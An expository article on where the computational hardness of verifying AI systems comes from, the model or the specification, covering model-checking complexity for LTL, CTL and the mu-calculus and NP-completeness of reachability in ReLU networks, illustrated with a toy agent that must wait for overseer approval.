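# Whether hardness in AI verification comes from the model or the specification

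## What it means to ask where the hardness comes from

Formal verification is the study of whether a system meets a stated requirement in every possible case, including cases nobody has tested. The system can be a chip, a program, a neural network or an agent that acts over many steps. The requirement, or specification, is written in a language with an exact meaning, such as a temporal logic or a set of linear inequalities. Given a system M and a specification S, the verification problem is to decide whether M satisfies S, written M ⊨ S. When the system is a mathematical structure and the specification is a logical sentence, computer scientists call this model checking, and *On the complexity of the model checking problem* (2012) defines it this way.

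Checking whether an AI system meets its specification often takes a lot of computation, and in some settings no algorithm can do it. This difficulty need not come from the neural network. Theezverification problem has two inputs, the system and the specification, and a rich enough specification language makes it hard even for a system that does nothing. Anyone who wants to make verification easier has to know which input is responsible, to decide whether to simplify the system or the specification language. A simpler language may be unable to express the requirement that mattered.

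A small example shows the difference between the model and the specification. The model is an agent with four states: idle, waiting, approved and acting. It starts in idle, moves to waiting when it asks a human overseer for permission, and stays there until permission arrives. It then moves to approved and on to acting, where it remains. This kind of model is called a transition system, and Axelsson, Lange and Somla (2007) give the standard definition in *The Complexity of Model Checking Higher-Order Fixpoint Logic*: a finite set of states, arrows from each state to its possible successors, and labels for the basic facts true in each state. The specification is the rule "never act before approval". To check it, we delete the approved state and look for a path from idle to acting. There is none, so the agent satisfies the rule. If a programmer adds a shortcut from waiting to acting, the path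 idle, waiting, acting remains after the deletion and is a counterexample.

### Data, expression and combined complexity

With four states the check is trivial. Complexity theory is about how the cost grows, and a problem with two inputs can grow in more than one way. Vardi (1982), in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages (Extended Abstract)*, separated these ways for databases, where the collection of data plays the part of the system and the query plays the part of the specification. Carried over to verification, his definitions are:

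- Data complexity: hold S fixed and study the set of systems M with M ⊨ S. The cost is a function of the size of M.
- Expression complexity: hold M fixed and study the set of specifications S with M ⊨ S. The cost is a function of the length of S.
- Combined complexity: let both vary and study the set of pairs (M, S) with M ⊨ S. The cost is a function of their joint size.

Vardi's later lecture *Database Queries* traces the distinction to an anomaly in the published results of 1979, which made queries in first-order logic look harder to evaluate than queries in a stronger language that contains it. The two results measured different things, since one let the query grow and the other let the data grow. Standard theory adds the two sizes together, which hides the difference. In Vardi's example, a typical database problem has size 10⁹ + 100, a billion for the data and a hundred for the query.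 Doubling the data gives 2·10⁹ + 100, and doubling the query gives 10⁹ + 200. Doubling the query barely changes the total, but it may make the problem far harder than doubling the data does. Which measure matters depends on the use. Census data stay the same for ten years while analysts run many queries on them, whereas a trading firm runs one query against constantly changing prices. Both situations also occur in AI, where a single safety rule is applied to each new model and a single deployed agent has a rulebook that keeps growing. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) already applies Vardi's three measures to the queries that its method puts to an autonomous agent.

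The data complexity of a language is an upper bound on the difficulty of checking any fixed specification in it, and the bound is tight if at least one specification reaches it. So the rule about approval can be easy to check even if other rules in the same language are very hard to check.

A lower bound on data or expression complexity carries over to combined complexity. Suppose it is hard to check arbitrary systems against one particular rule S₀. An algorithm for the combined problem would solve this problem too, since it could be run on the pair (M, S₀) for any system M. The only extra work is writing down S₀, whose length is constant, so the combined problem is at least as hard. The same argument works with one fixed system and arbitrary rules. Axelsson and colleagues call the transfer trivial and add that upper bounds go the other way, since an algorithm for all pairs also handles pairs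 with one side fixed. However, a lower bound on the combined problem alone does not show whether the hardness comes from the system or the rule.

### Size depends on the encoding

Size here means the length of the text that describes M or S to the algorithm. One object can have long and short descriptions, so the encoding can be a third source of hardness. Vardi at first used the term "query complexity" and changed it for this reason. The same query, which multiplies a table R by itself ten times, can be written as the expression R × R × … × R or as the shorter expression R¹⁰. The choice doesn't affect data complexity, because a fixed query has a constant length either way.

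The same is true of rules for agents. For example, the rule "do not act in the first million steps" takes about a million symbols in a language that can count only by repeating the word "next". If the language writes numbers in binary, the number takes only 20 digits. An algorithm that steps through the whole period does the same work on both versions, but its running time is linear in the length of the first and exponential in the length of the second.

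On the system side, one can describe the four-state agent by listing its states and arrows, or by giving two yes/no variables and a short program that updates them. With 30 variables, the program may still fit on a page, but the list has more than a billion states, and a check that takes time linear in the length of the list takes time exponential in the length of the program. Verification tools try to limit this growth with compressed representations, especially binary decision diagrams, which store a large set of states as a graph with shared parts. Users had noticed that the diagrams sometimes grow exponentially anyway. In *The size of BDDs and other data structures*, Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf proved that no kind of data structure of polynomial size can always represent the set of valid initial states, so a better diagram would not solve the problem in general. Researchers also disagree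 about whether the extra computation needed to verify quantised neural networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, comes from the network or from the specification.

### The complexity classes

The results on verification can be stated with a few complexity classes. In the table, n is the length of the input, and a machine that "may guess" answers yes if at least one sequence of guesses leads to yes.

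| Class | Problems that a machine can solve with |
|---|---|
| NLOGSPACE | working memory proportional to log n, if it may guess |
| P | time polynomial in n |
| NP | time polynomial in n, if it may guess; equivalently, a yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check |
| PSPACE | memory polynomial in n, and no limit on time |
| EXPTIME | time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |
| NEXPTIME | the same time as EXPTIME, if it may guess |
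| EXPSPACE | memory 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |

Each class contains the ones above it. Undecidable problems lie outside all of them, because no algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. The standard example is whether a given program halts. By Rice's theorem, any non-trivial question about which inputs a program accepts is also undecidable in general. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes both facts. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation, and complete if it is also in the class.

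The check on the four-state agent belongs at the top of the table. A nondeterministic machine can guess a path from idle that avoids the approved state and follow it, storing only its current state and step count. If the agent had a million states, identifying the current one would still take only 20 bits.

Some of the containments are provably strict. P is smaller than EXPTIME, and PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE. The proofs use a diagonal argument. A machine with exponentially more time (or memory) can simulate each weaker machine on that machine's own description and return the opposite answer, so it differs from every weaker machine on at least one input. NP and NEXPTIME differ for a similar reason. Because P is smaller than EXPTIME, an EXPTIME-hard verification problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems the same conclusion is conditional, because nobody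 has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of them brings a solution to P versus NP any closer. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns polynomials and arithmetic circuits. In a report on the two proofs, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) cites Oxford researcher Varun Kanade's view that P versus NP still needs new methods.

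One of the October results does change how to read older papers on verification. The standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new exponent, which is of order n·log log n/√(log n) and so grows slightly more slowly than n. NP-hardness still rules out a polynomial algorithm unless P = NP, but it no longer suggests time 2^(cn). *Epistemic Logic Programs* (Eiter, Fichte and colleagues, 2024), for example, derives some of its running-time lower bounds from the hypothesis. Those bounds have lost their support, though they may still be true, and the results that place problems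 in complexity classes stand. The new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. It gives no speedup for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Holding one side fixed

Vardi's definitions lead to a test for the source of hardness, which is to fix either the specification or the system and let the other grow. If the problem is still hard with the specification fixed, systems alone are enough to make it hard, and if it is still hard with the system fixed, specifications alone are enough. A problem can be hard in both cases or in neither. Each case also requires checking how the growing side is encoded, because a change of notation can raise or lower the problem's complexity by an exponential.

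For the database languages that Vardi studied, the hardness usually comes from the specification. First-order queries need only logarithmic memory as the data grow, but evaluating them is PSPACE-complete as the query grows. The corresponding classes are P and EXPTIME for first-order logic with recursion, and NP and NEXPTIME for existential second-order logic, in which a query can begin "there is a relation such that". All three gaps are proved, so they don't depend on whether P equals NP.

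Axelsson and colleagues give a purer case. Higher-order fixpoint logic is a temporal logic whose formulas can define functions on sets of states, functions on those functions, and so on. Checking its formulas takes more time than any fixed tower of exponentials, even on one fixed system with a single state, no transitions and no labels. Nothing in that system could be hard to analyse, so all the hardness comes from the formula, which encodes the run of a Turing machine by using functions of higher and higher level to represent positions on an enormous tape.

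The same logic also yields the opposite result if the level of the functions is capped at some k of at least 2 and the number of their arguments is capped too. Verification then stays within EXPTIME when the system is fixed, but can take k-fold exponential time, 2^(2^…) with k twos, when the formula is fixed. This is because a single formula can encode the machine while the labels on the system's states encode the machine's input. The specification contributes more of the hardness in Vardi's languages, but this is not a general law, so each new pairing of systems with a specification language has to be tested separately.

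For CTL, a temporal logic about branching futures, neither the model nor the specification alone accounts for the full hardness of model checking. Afrati, Andronikos and colleagues (2018), in *On relating CTL to Datalog*, report that the problem is NLOGSPACE-complete for a fixed formula and can be solved in logarithmic space for a fixed system. When both vary, it is P-complete, a result that *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* traces to 1986. A long formula can alternate "some next state" with "every next state" through a large graph, which amounts to evaluating a circuit layer by layer. A fixed formula allows only a fixed number of alternations, and a fixed system leaves little to evaluate. If NLOGSPACE and P differ, as most theorists believe, the extra hardness comes from letting both the formula and the system vary.

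Treating the specification as fixed can also hide a long running time. An algorithm that takes |M|^|S| steps is polynomial in the size of the system for every fixed specification, so it looks efficient in terms of data complexity. But on a system of size 10⁹ with a specification of length 10, it would take 10⁹⁰ steps. Vardi contrasts this with running times of the form c^|S|·|M|^d, for constants c and d, where the exponent on the system's size doesn't depend on the length of the specification. With c = 2 and d = 1, the same check takes about 10¹² steps, which is feasible.

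All these results concern the worst case. A hardness proof constructs particular inputs, often very artificial ones, such as a network built to encode a logical puzzle. It is good evidence that no verifier will be fast on every input, but weak evidence about any one trained network. *AI and Intro Theory* treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, since current tools handle many practical instances well. *Lifted Relational Algebra with Recursion and Connections to Modal Logic* (2016) notes that some algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems, including model checking, work reasonably well in practice, while some for provably polynomial problems perform very badly. It suggests that the usual measures of complexity leave out the size of a formula's output. Upper bounds call for equal caution, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Computational Complexity's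 *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat the 3-SAT solvers engineers already have.

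## Temporal-logic specifications and the size of the system

Temporal logics are the standard languages for stating requirements on systems that run without a fixed end, such as circuits, network protocols and agents. The two best known are LTL, which describes single runs, and CTL, which describes the tree of possible futures. Theorists know how hard each logic is to check when the formula is fixed, when the system is fixed and when both vary, so temporal logic is useful for studying where hardness comes from.

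An LTL formula combines basic facts, such as "waiting" or "approved", with the usual logical connectives and four operators about time. X p means p is true at the next step, F p means p is true eventually, and G p means p is true from now on. p U q means p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true. The rule "never act before approval" is written (¬acting U approved) ∨ G ¬acting, where the second half covers runs in which approval never comes. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

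### How LTL model checking works

The usual method comes from Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986). It turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it. *Verification*, by Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, sets out the procedure in its modern form. The method can be illustrated with the four-state agent, which goes from idle to waiting to approved to acting, and a new rule that every request eventually gets approval: G(waiting → F approved).

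1. Negate the formula. The result describes the runs that break the rule: F(waiting ∧ G ¬approved), or "at some point the agent is waiting and approval never comes".
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly these runs. Because runs are infinite, it has no last state to check. It is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough here. In the state "searching", the automaton just reads. Whenever the agent is waiting, the automaton may guess that approval will never come and switch to the accepting state "committed", where it can continue only while approval stays absent.
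3. Take the product of the system and the automaton. Its states are pairs, one state from each, and both halves move together. The example has 4 × 2 = 8 pairs.
4. Test the product for emptiness. It accepts some run exactly if the search can reach an accepting pair that lies on a cycle.

The agent can stay in waiting, so the pair (waiting, committed) has an arrow to itself. The agent therefore breaks the rule, and the counterexample is the run in which it enters waiting and stays there forever because the overseer never answers.

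One could also build an automaton for the rule and test whether it accepts all the system's runs. That requires complementing the automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. Negating the formula before building the automaton avoids this step and adds only one symbol to the formula.

Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking* describes how to build the automaton for any formula. Each state is a guess about which subformulas are true of the rest of the run. A guess must be consistent, so it contains exactly one of p and ¬p, and it contains "p and q" exactly if it contains both parts. Consecutive guesses must also agree. If the current guess contains X p, the next must contain p. If the current guess contains p U q, then either it also contains q, or it contains p and the next guess contains p U q again. These checks alone would let the automaton postpone q forever, so the acceptance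 condition requires that q eventually holds whenever a guess contains p U q. A formula with n subformulas allows at most 2ⁿ consistent guesses, and some extra bookkeeping brings the size of the automaton to 2^O(n).

For some formulas, every construction produces an exponentially large automaton. Esparza and colleagues prove this with a set of bit strings that can be read as a rule for an agent. Suppose supervisors issue authorisation codes of n bits, and the agent must later present a code that one of them has already issued. An LTL formula of length about n² can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it needs a different state for each possible set of codes issued so far. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is 65,536 for 4-bit codes and more than four billion for 5-bit codes. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can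 guess, which removes about one exponential, but it still needs exponentially many states. A runtime monitor, which follows a single run as it happens, generally needs a deterministic automaton and so may need doubly exponentially many states.

The product has at most |M| · 2^O(|S|) pairs, and the emptiness test takes time linear in that number. LTL model checking therefore takes time linear in the size of the system and exponential in the size of the formula. It needs much less memory, because the algorithm can compute the successors of a pair when it needs them instead of storing the whole product. A machine that guesses a violating run stores only the current pair, the accepting pair it must return to, and a counter. This takes memory proportional to log |M| + |S|, which puts the problem in PSPACE. When the formula is fixed, the memory needed grows only with log |M|, and the data complexity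 is NLOGSPACE-complete.

LTL model checking is also PSPACE-hard, even when the system is fixed and only the formula varies. A system that can produce its labels in every possible order satisfies ¬φ exactly if no run satisfies φ, so checking it solves the emptiness problem for LTL formulas. That problem is PSPACE-complete, because a formula of polynomial length can describe the computations of any machine with polynomial memory. The formula divides the run into blocks, one for each step of the computation, and uses nested X operators to compare each memory cell with the same cell in the next block.

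### Why CTL is cheaper on an explicit description

In CTL, each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over futures, A for "in every future" or E for "in some future". The formula AG(waiting → EF approved) means that approval is still possible whenever the agent is waiting. The four-state agent satisfies this formula, although it breaks the LTL rule that approval always comes. LTL can't express the CTL rule, because an LTL formula can't refer to futures that a run did not take.

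*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm that checks a CTL formula by starting with its shortest subformulas and recording which are true at each state. For EF approved, the algorithm marks the approved state, then follows the transitions backwards and marks waiting and idle. The acting state stays unmarked because no path leads from it to approved. The implication "waiting → EF approved" is then true in all four states, and so is the whole formula. Each subformula takes one pass over the system, so the running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the number of states and transitions. The paper's program could check machines with several hundred states in seconds.

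A single pass is enough for CTL because the truth of a subformula depends only on the current state, so the algorithm can store it as one bit per state. In LTL, the truth of `F approved` depends on the rest of the run, so it can differ between two runs through the same state. The LTL algorithm therefore has to track combinations of possible truth values for the subformulas, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

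| On an explicit description | LTL | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | system × 2^O(formula) | system × formula |
| Data complexity | NLOGSPACE-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Expression complexity | PSPACE-complete | logarithmic space |
| Combined complexity | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |

With the formula fixed, the two logics are equally hard. All of the difference between them comes from the specification.

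CTL is fast to check but limited in what it can express. Engineers often want a rule to hold only on fair runs, where certain events happen infinitely often. For the agent, a fair run could be one on which the overseer keeps answering. CTL can't express that something eventually happens on every fair run. Clarke and colleagues solved this by adding to the system's description a list of sets of states that a fair run must visit infinitely often. The quantifiers A and E then range over fair runs only, and the order of the running time stays the same. This moves part of the requirement from S to M, so the division between system and specification depends partly on where the engineer puts the requirement.

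### A million states and twenty rules

Suppose an agent has a million states and its specification is an LTL formula with 20 operators. If each operator doubles the size of the automaton, the automaton has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states and the product has about 10¹² pairs of states. At a million pairs per second, the check takes about 12 days.

Now suppose the specification is a list of 20 rules with one operator each, such as "never delete the log". Each rule needs a two-state automaton, so each product has two million pairs. The 20 checks cover 40 million pairs and take 40 seconds. Another rule on the list would add two seconds, while another operator in the long formula would double its 12-day running time. A CTL formula with 20 operators needs about 20 passes over the million states, which would take 20 seconds at the same speed.

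Splitting a conjunction in this way doesn't change the result, because an LTL formula has to hold on all runs, and all runs satisfy "A and B" exactly if all runs satisfy A and all runs satisfy B. A run breaks the conjunction if it breaks at least one rule, so the automaton for the negated formula can pick one rule nondeterministically at the start and check only that one. The sizes of the small automata then add up instead of multiplying. The bound of 2²⁰ therefore greatly overstates the automaton's size for a 20-operator formula that is a list of rules.

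A disjunction can't be checked one part at a time. Every run of the agent from the waiting state either reaches the acting state or waits forever, but neither part is true of every run. The assumptions in a rule can't be checked separately either. The rule "if a₁, …, aₙ all hold, then g" fails only on a run that satisfies every assumption and violates g, so the search has to track all the assumptions on the same run.

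Checking whether one run can meet several conditions can be hard even if each condition is trivial to check alone. Emerson and Lei (1985), in *Modalities for Model Checking*, point out that it is NP-hard to decide whether some run visits each of n given kinds of state at least once. This is because a 3-SAT problem can be encoded as such a question. The system is a series of forks, and going left or right at a fork makes one variable true or false. The state after each fork is labelled with every clause that the choice satisfies, so a run that collects all the labels is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

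Checking whether a system has a run that visits each of n kinds of state infinitely often takes only linear time, which Emerson and Lei found surprising. Such a run must end up in a region where every state can reach every other, and it can keep revisiting any state in that region. The algorithm therefore only has to find a reachable region that contains all n kinds, so many common fairness assumptions can be added, even in large numbers, with little extra computation.

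### The debate over linear and branching time

These running times started a long dispute about which logic to use. In the early 1980s CTL looked like the obvious choice for automatic verification, since its algorithm was linear and LTL model checking was PSPACE-complete. Lichtenstein and Pnueli objected in 1985 that one should measure how running time grows with the formula separately from how it grows with the system, as Vardi had done for databases. Formulas are short and systems are large, so in their view the growth with the system matters most. Their own LTL algorithm was exponential in the formula but only quadratic in the system. They judged LTL at least as good for verification, since it can also express kinds of fairness that CTL cannot. Esparza and colleagues likewise write that the exponential growth of the automaton rarely appears in practice, and that LTL model checking is challenging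 because of its linear dependence on the system.

Emerson and Lei replied that the same argument favours branching time. If the complexity of checking LTL is acceptable, so is that of checking CTL*, a logic that allows any LTL formula after A or E and contains both LTL and CTL. Their proof uses a procedure that calls an LTL algorithm as a subroutine. The procedure starts with the innermost quantified part of the formula, finds the states where that part is true, and gives them a new label. This label then serves as a basic fact in the next part outwards. The number of calls is at most the length of the formula, so the total complexity is of the same order as for LTL.

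Quantifiers over futures therefore add almost no complexity, and the exponential running time comes from the LTL formulas between them. Emerson and Lei concluded that the real choice is which combinations of operators to allow after a quantifier. CTL allows a single operator and is easy to check, CTL* allows any combination and is PSPACE-complete, and some fragments of LTL fall in between. This seems the most useful result of the exchange because it traces the hardness to a particular part of the specification language.

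Vardi (1998), in *Linear vs. Branching Time*, called CTL's computational superiority "perhaps illusory" and argued that in many settings linear-time verification is no harder, and often easier. Part of CTL's apparent advantage comes from comparing different formulas. On requirements that both logics can express, LTL tools often do much the same work as CTL tools. In 2001 Vardi added that CTL is unintuitive and doesn't lend itself to checking a system part by part. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) also notes that designers often prefer linear-time languages, and that tools such as SPIN accept them. Unlike these arguments about convenience, the arguments about complexity concern systems that interact with an environment.

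### Open systems and assumptions about the environment

The algorithms above treat a system as closed, so every arrow in it is always available. This is unrealistic for the four-state agent, because the overseer controls the arrow from waiting to approved and can refuse approval. The agent satisfies AG(waiting → EF approved) when treated as closed, but if the overseer always refuses, it can never reach approved. *Module checking* therefore requires an open system to satisfy its specification in every environment. In the example, the formula must hold however the overseer restricts the arrows they control.

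For LTL the problem stays the same, because an environment can only remove runs, and if all runs satisfy a formula, so do those that remain. For CTL the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, and for CTL* it becomes 2EXPTIME-complete, where 2EXPTIME means time 2 to the power of an exponential. A formula that mixes A and E can be true of the whole tree of futures and false after the environment has cut off some branches, so the algorithm has to account for every way of cutting them. On closed systems CTL is P-complete and LTL is PSPACE-complete, so moving to open systems reverses their order of difficulty. Module checking is also harder than ordinary model checking when the branching-time formula is fixed and only the system grows.

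This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to many common CTL rules. Existing tools give the right answer, or need only a small adjustment, for rules requiring that something always holds, can happen, or always remains possible. The approval rule is close to the last kind.

Requiring a rule to hold in every environment is often too strict, since no agent can guarantee approval from an overseer who never answers. Engineers therefore check a module under an assumption about its environment, for example that the overseer answers every request. If the assumption and the rule are both written in LTL, this means model checking the formula "assumption → rule", which stays in PSPACE.

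The problem becomes much harder if the guarantee is in CTL. Vardi (1995), in *On the complexity of modular model checking*, proved that checking a CTL guarantee under an LTL assumption is EXPSPACE-complete, even if the guarantee may quantify only over all futures. The running time of his algorithm is linear in the size of the module and of the guarantee but doubly exponential in the size of the assumption. Constants aside, an assumption of length 5 can multiply the running time by 2³², or about four billion. Turning an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton involves the same doubly exponential growth. The version that uses LTL throughout is in PSPACE, which is provably smaller than EXPSPACE, so no algorithm can solve the CTL version in polynomial space.

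Vardi's results support his claim that CTL's advantage depends on the setting. They also limit Lichtenstein and Pnueli's argument. Exponential growth in the length of the formula is harmless if the formula is short, and the formula usually is short for a closed system with a list of separate rules. But assumptions are also part of the specification, and they can't be split up and checked separately. An accurate description of how people respond to an agent could be much longer than the rule the agent must obey.

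### Systems described by their components

All these running times are for explicit descriptions, which list every state. Engineers usually describe a system as components that run side by side, and the whole system's states are the combinations of the components' states. A system of 40 yes-or-no components can have 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and storing one bit for each takes 137 gigabytes. Every further component doubles the number, so a system of 300 can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

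*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) calls this growth, known as state explosion, the main problem in model checking. The same growth occurs with other short descriptions of large systems, including transformers.

Galperin and Wigderson studied this effect for graphs in 1983. They described a graph by a small circuit that takes the names of two vertices and computes whether an edge joins them. With names of n bits, the circuit can describe a graph of 2ⁿ vertices, and simple questions about the graph can become intractable in the size of the circuit. Memory logarithmic in 2ⁿ is proportional to n, so an upper bound of NLOGSPACE in the size of the graph becomes PSPACE in the size of the circuit. Time polynomial in 2ⁿ is exponential in n, so an upper bound of P becomes EXPTIME.

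A checker doesn't have to store the whole system, though. Gaudel and colleagues explain that an LTL algorithm can work directly on the components M₁, …, Mₖ, using memory of order (log |M₁| + … + log |Mₖ|)² for a fixed formula. For 40 components with two states each, this is 40² = 1,600 bits, up to a constant factor. To find out whether one state can reach another in 2⁴⁰ steps, the algorithm tries each possible midpoint and solves the two halves in turn, each with half the steps, reusing the same memory. The recursion has 40 levels, and the algorithm stores one 40-bit midpoint at each.

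The algorithm saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time, because it may try a trillion midpoints at every level. Practical tools strike a balance between memory and time. For example, SPIN generates states only as its search reaches them, which helps if the search finds a violation early or if most combinations never occur.

Such savings are also possible for branching time, though researchers long believed otherwise. The CTL algorithm of Clarke and colleagues marks all states with the short subformulas before it moves on to longer ones, so it seems to need the whole system in memory. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) gives an algorithm that avoids this. It starts with the whole formula at the initial state and evaluates a subformula at another state only when it needs the result. It then discards the result and recomputes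 it if necessary. The depth of this recursion is at most the length of the formula, so the memory is of order m · log²(mn) for a formula of length m and a system of n states. For a formula of length 20 and the 40-component system, that is about 40,000 bits instead of a trillion, again up to a constant factor.

CTL model checking of concurrent programs, meaning systems given as a set of interacting components, is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete even for a single fixed formula. To prove hardness, Kupferman and colleagues take any Turing machine with limited memory and build one component for each cell of its tape. Each component's state records the symbol in its cell and, if the machine's head is there, the machine's internal state. When the head moves, two neighbouring components change together. The formula, EF accept, means that some run reaches an accepting state. It has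 one operator and is the same for every machine, so the hardness comes entirely from the system and the way its components encode it.

Model checking concurrent programs is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and CTL, whether the formula is fixed or varies, so the difference at issue in the debate over the two logics disappears. CTL's linear running time is an advantage only when the input already lists every state.

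The choice of language still matters, but the line between easy and hard languages is now in a different place. The alternation-free mu-calculus is a logic in which a formula can define a set of states by repetition. It can describe games between an agent and its environment. Suppose the agent chooses the next step in some states and the environment chooses in the others, and the rule is "the agent can force approval". An algorithm starts with the set of approved states. It repeatedly adds each agent state with at least one move into the set, and each environment state whose moves all lead into the set, until nothing changes. The agent can force approval from exactly the states in the final set. The "alternation-free" restriction rules out certain ways of nesting these repetitions.

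On an explicit description this logic takes no more time than CTL, as the algorithm is again linear in the formula and in the system. CTL formulas also translate into it with only a linear increase in length. The difference appears in the data complexity, where Kupferman and colleagues proved these results:

| With the formula fixed | Explicit description | Concurrent program |
|---|---|---|
| CTL and CTL* | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
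| Alternation-free mu-calculus | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The gap again comes from the number of switches between "some next state" and "every next state". The length of a CTL formula limits that number, but a short formula about a game switches at every turn. The game can last as many turns as the system has states, which could be a trillion for a system of 40 components.

Nobody has proved that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, so the gap between the two logics is only probable. But the EXPTIME result unconditionally rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for concurrent programs, even for one fixed formula expressing that the agent can force acceptance when it and its environment take turns. The PSPACE result for EF accept rules one out only if P differs from PSPACE.

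## Feedforward networks checked against linear constraints

A feedforward neural network computes its output in a single pass, so a requirement on it needs no temporal operators. Linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs can express many useful requirements, such as "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1.5". This language is much simpler than LTL, but checking a network against it is still intractable in the worst case unless P = NP.

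Most of the theory concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them to a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the sum. The neuron is active if the sum is positive, in which case ReLU passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. As a small example, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

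max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference if x₁ is larger.

The reachability problem is to decide whether some input that meets a list of linear constraints makes a network produce an output that meets a second such list. To verify a rule, one checks whether the network can reach a violation. The rule above fails exactly if some input between 0 and 1 produces an output greater than 1.5. If a rule contains several output constraints, one can test each separately. For example, an image classifier is robust around a given picture if the correct class keeps the highest score as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. With 100 classes, checking this takes 99 reachability queries, one for each wrong class.

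### Guessing which neurons are active

In 2017, Katz and colleagues stated that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their paper introduced Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming. Reluplex lets some neurons temporarily violate their ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case when the repairs fail.

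To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. The input consists of real numbers, and the argument put no bound on how many digits they might need. Their repair is to guess one bit per ReLU neuron instead:

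1. Guess whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive.
2. Replace each ReLU equation with linear constraints. For an active neuron, the sum is at least 0 and the output equals the sum. For an inactive neuron, the sum is at most 0 and the output is 0.
3. Add the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.
4. Solve the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time.

The network for max(x₁, x₂) has three ReLU neurons, each either active or inactive, which gives eight possible patterns. Suppose both inputs are between 0 and 1, and we want to check whether the output can exceed 1.5. If the neurons for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ are active and the third is inactive, the output equals x₁. The linear program then requires x₁ to be at most 1 and more than 1.5, so it has no solution. The linear programs for the other seven patterns have no solution either, so the output cannot exceed 1.5 for these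 inputs.

By this argument, the hardness comes from the ReLU neurons. A network with k of them has at most 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive neurons, so reachability takes polynomial time if k is fixed. Without any ReLU neurons, it is a single linear program. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that checking whether all allowed inputs produce allowed outputs is also in P for networks without ReLU neurons. With ReLU neurons, this problem is in coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof.

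The expression complexity follows from the same count. For a fixed network, k is a constant, so the check requires a constant number of linear programs, and their size grows only in proportion to the list of constraints. Lengthening the list therefore can't make the problem hard for that network.

### Turning a formula into a network

To prove NP-hardness, one translates 3-SAT into reachability. The original translations by Katz and colleagues and by another group had errors, because they didn't reliably force real-valued inputs to behave like true and false. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a corrected version and illustrate it with this formula:

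(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃)

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small subnetworks, called gadgets, do the work of the logical connectives:

- not(x) = 1 − x.
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The "and" gadget adds up the results for the clauses, so its output is 3 exactly if all three clauses are true.

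The input (0, 1, 1, 0) makes X₁ and X₂ true, so each clause gives 1 and the total is 3. With the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the first clause gives 0 and the total is 2.

However, the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is ½, each "or" gadget computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 1½) = 1, so the total is 3 for this formula and would reach the target for any other formula too. A further gadget rules this out:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

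The function bool(x) equals 0 if and only if x is 0 or 1; for example, bool(½) = −½. The output specification requires bool(x) = 0 for every input and a total of 3. The network can meet this specification if and only if the formula has a solution, so an efficient reachability algorithm would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

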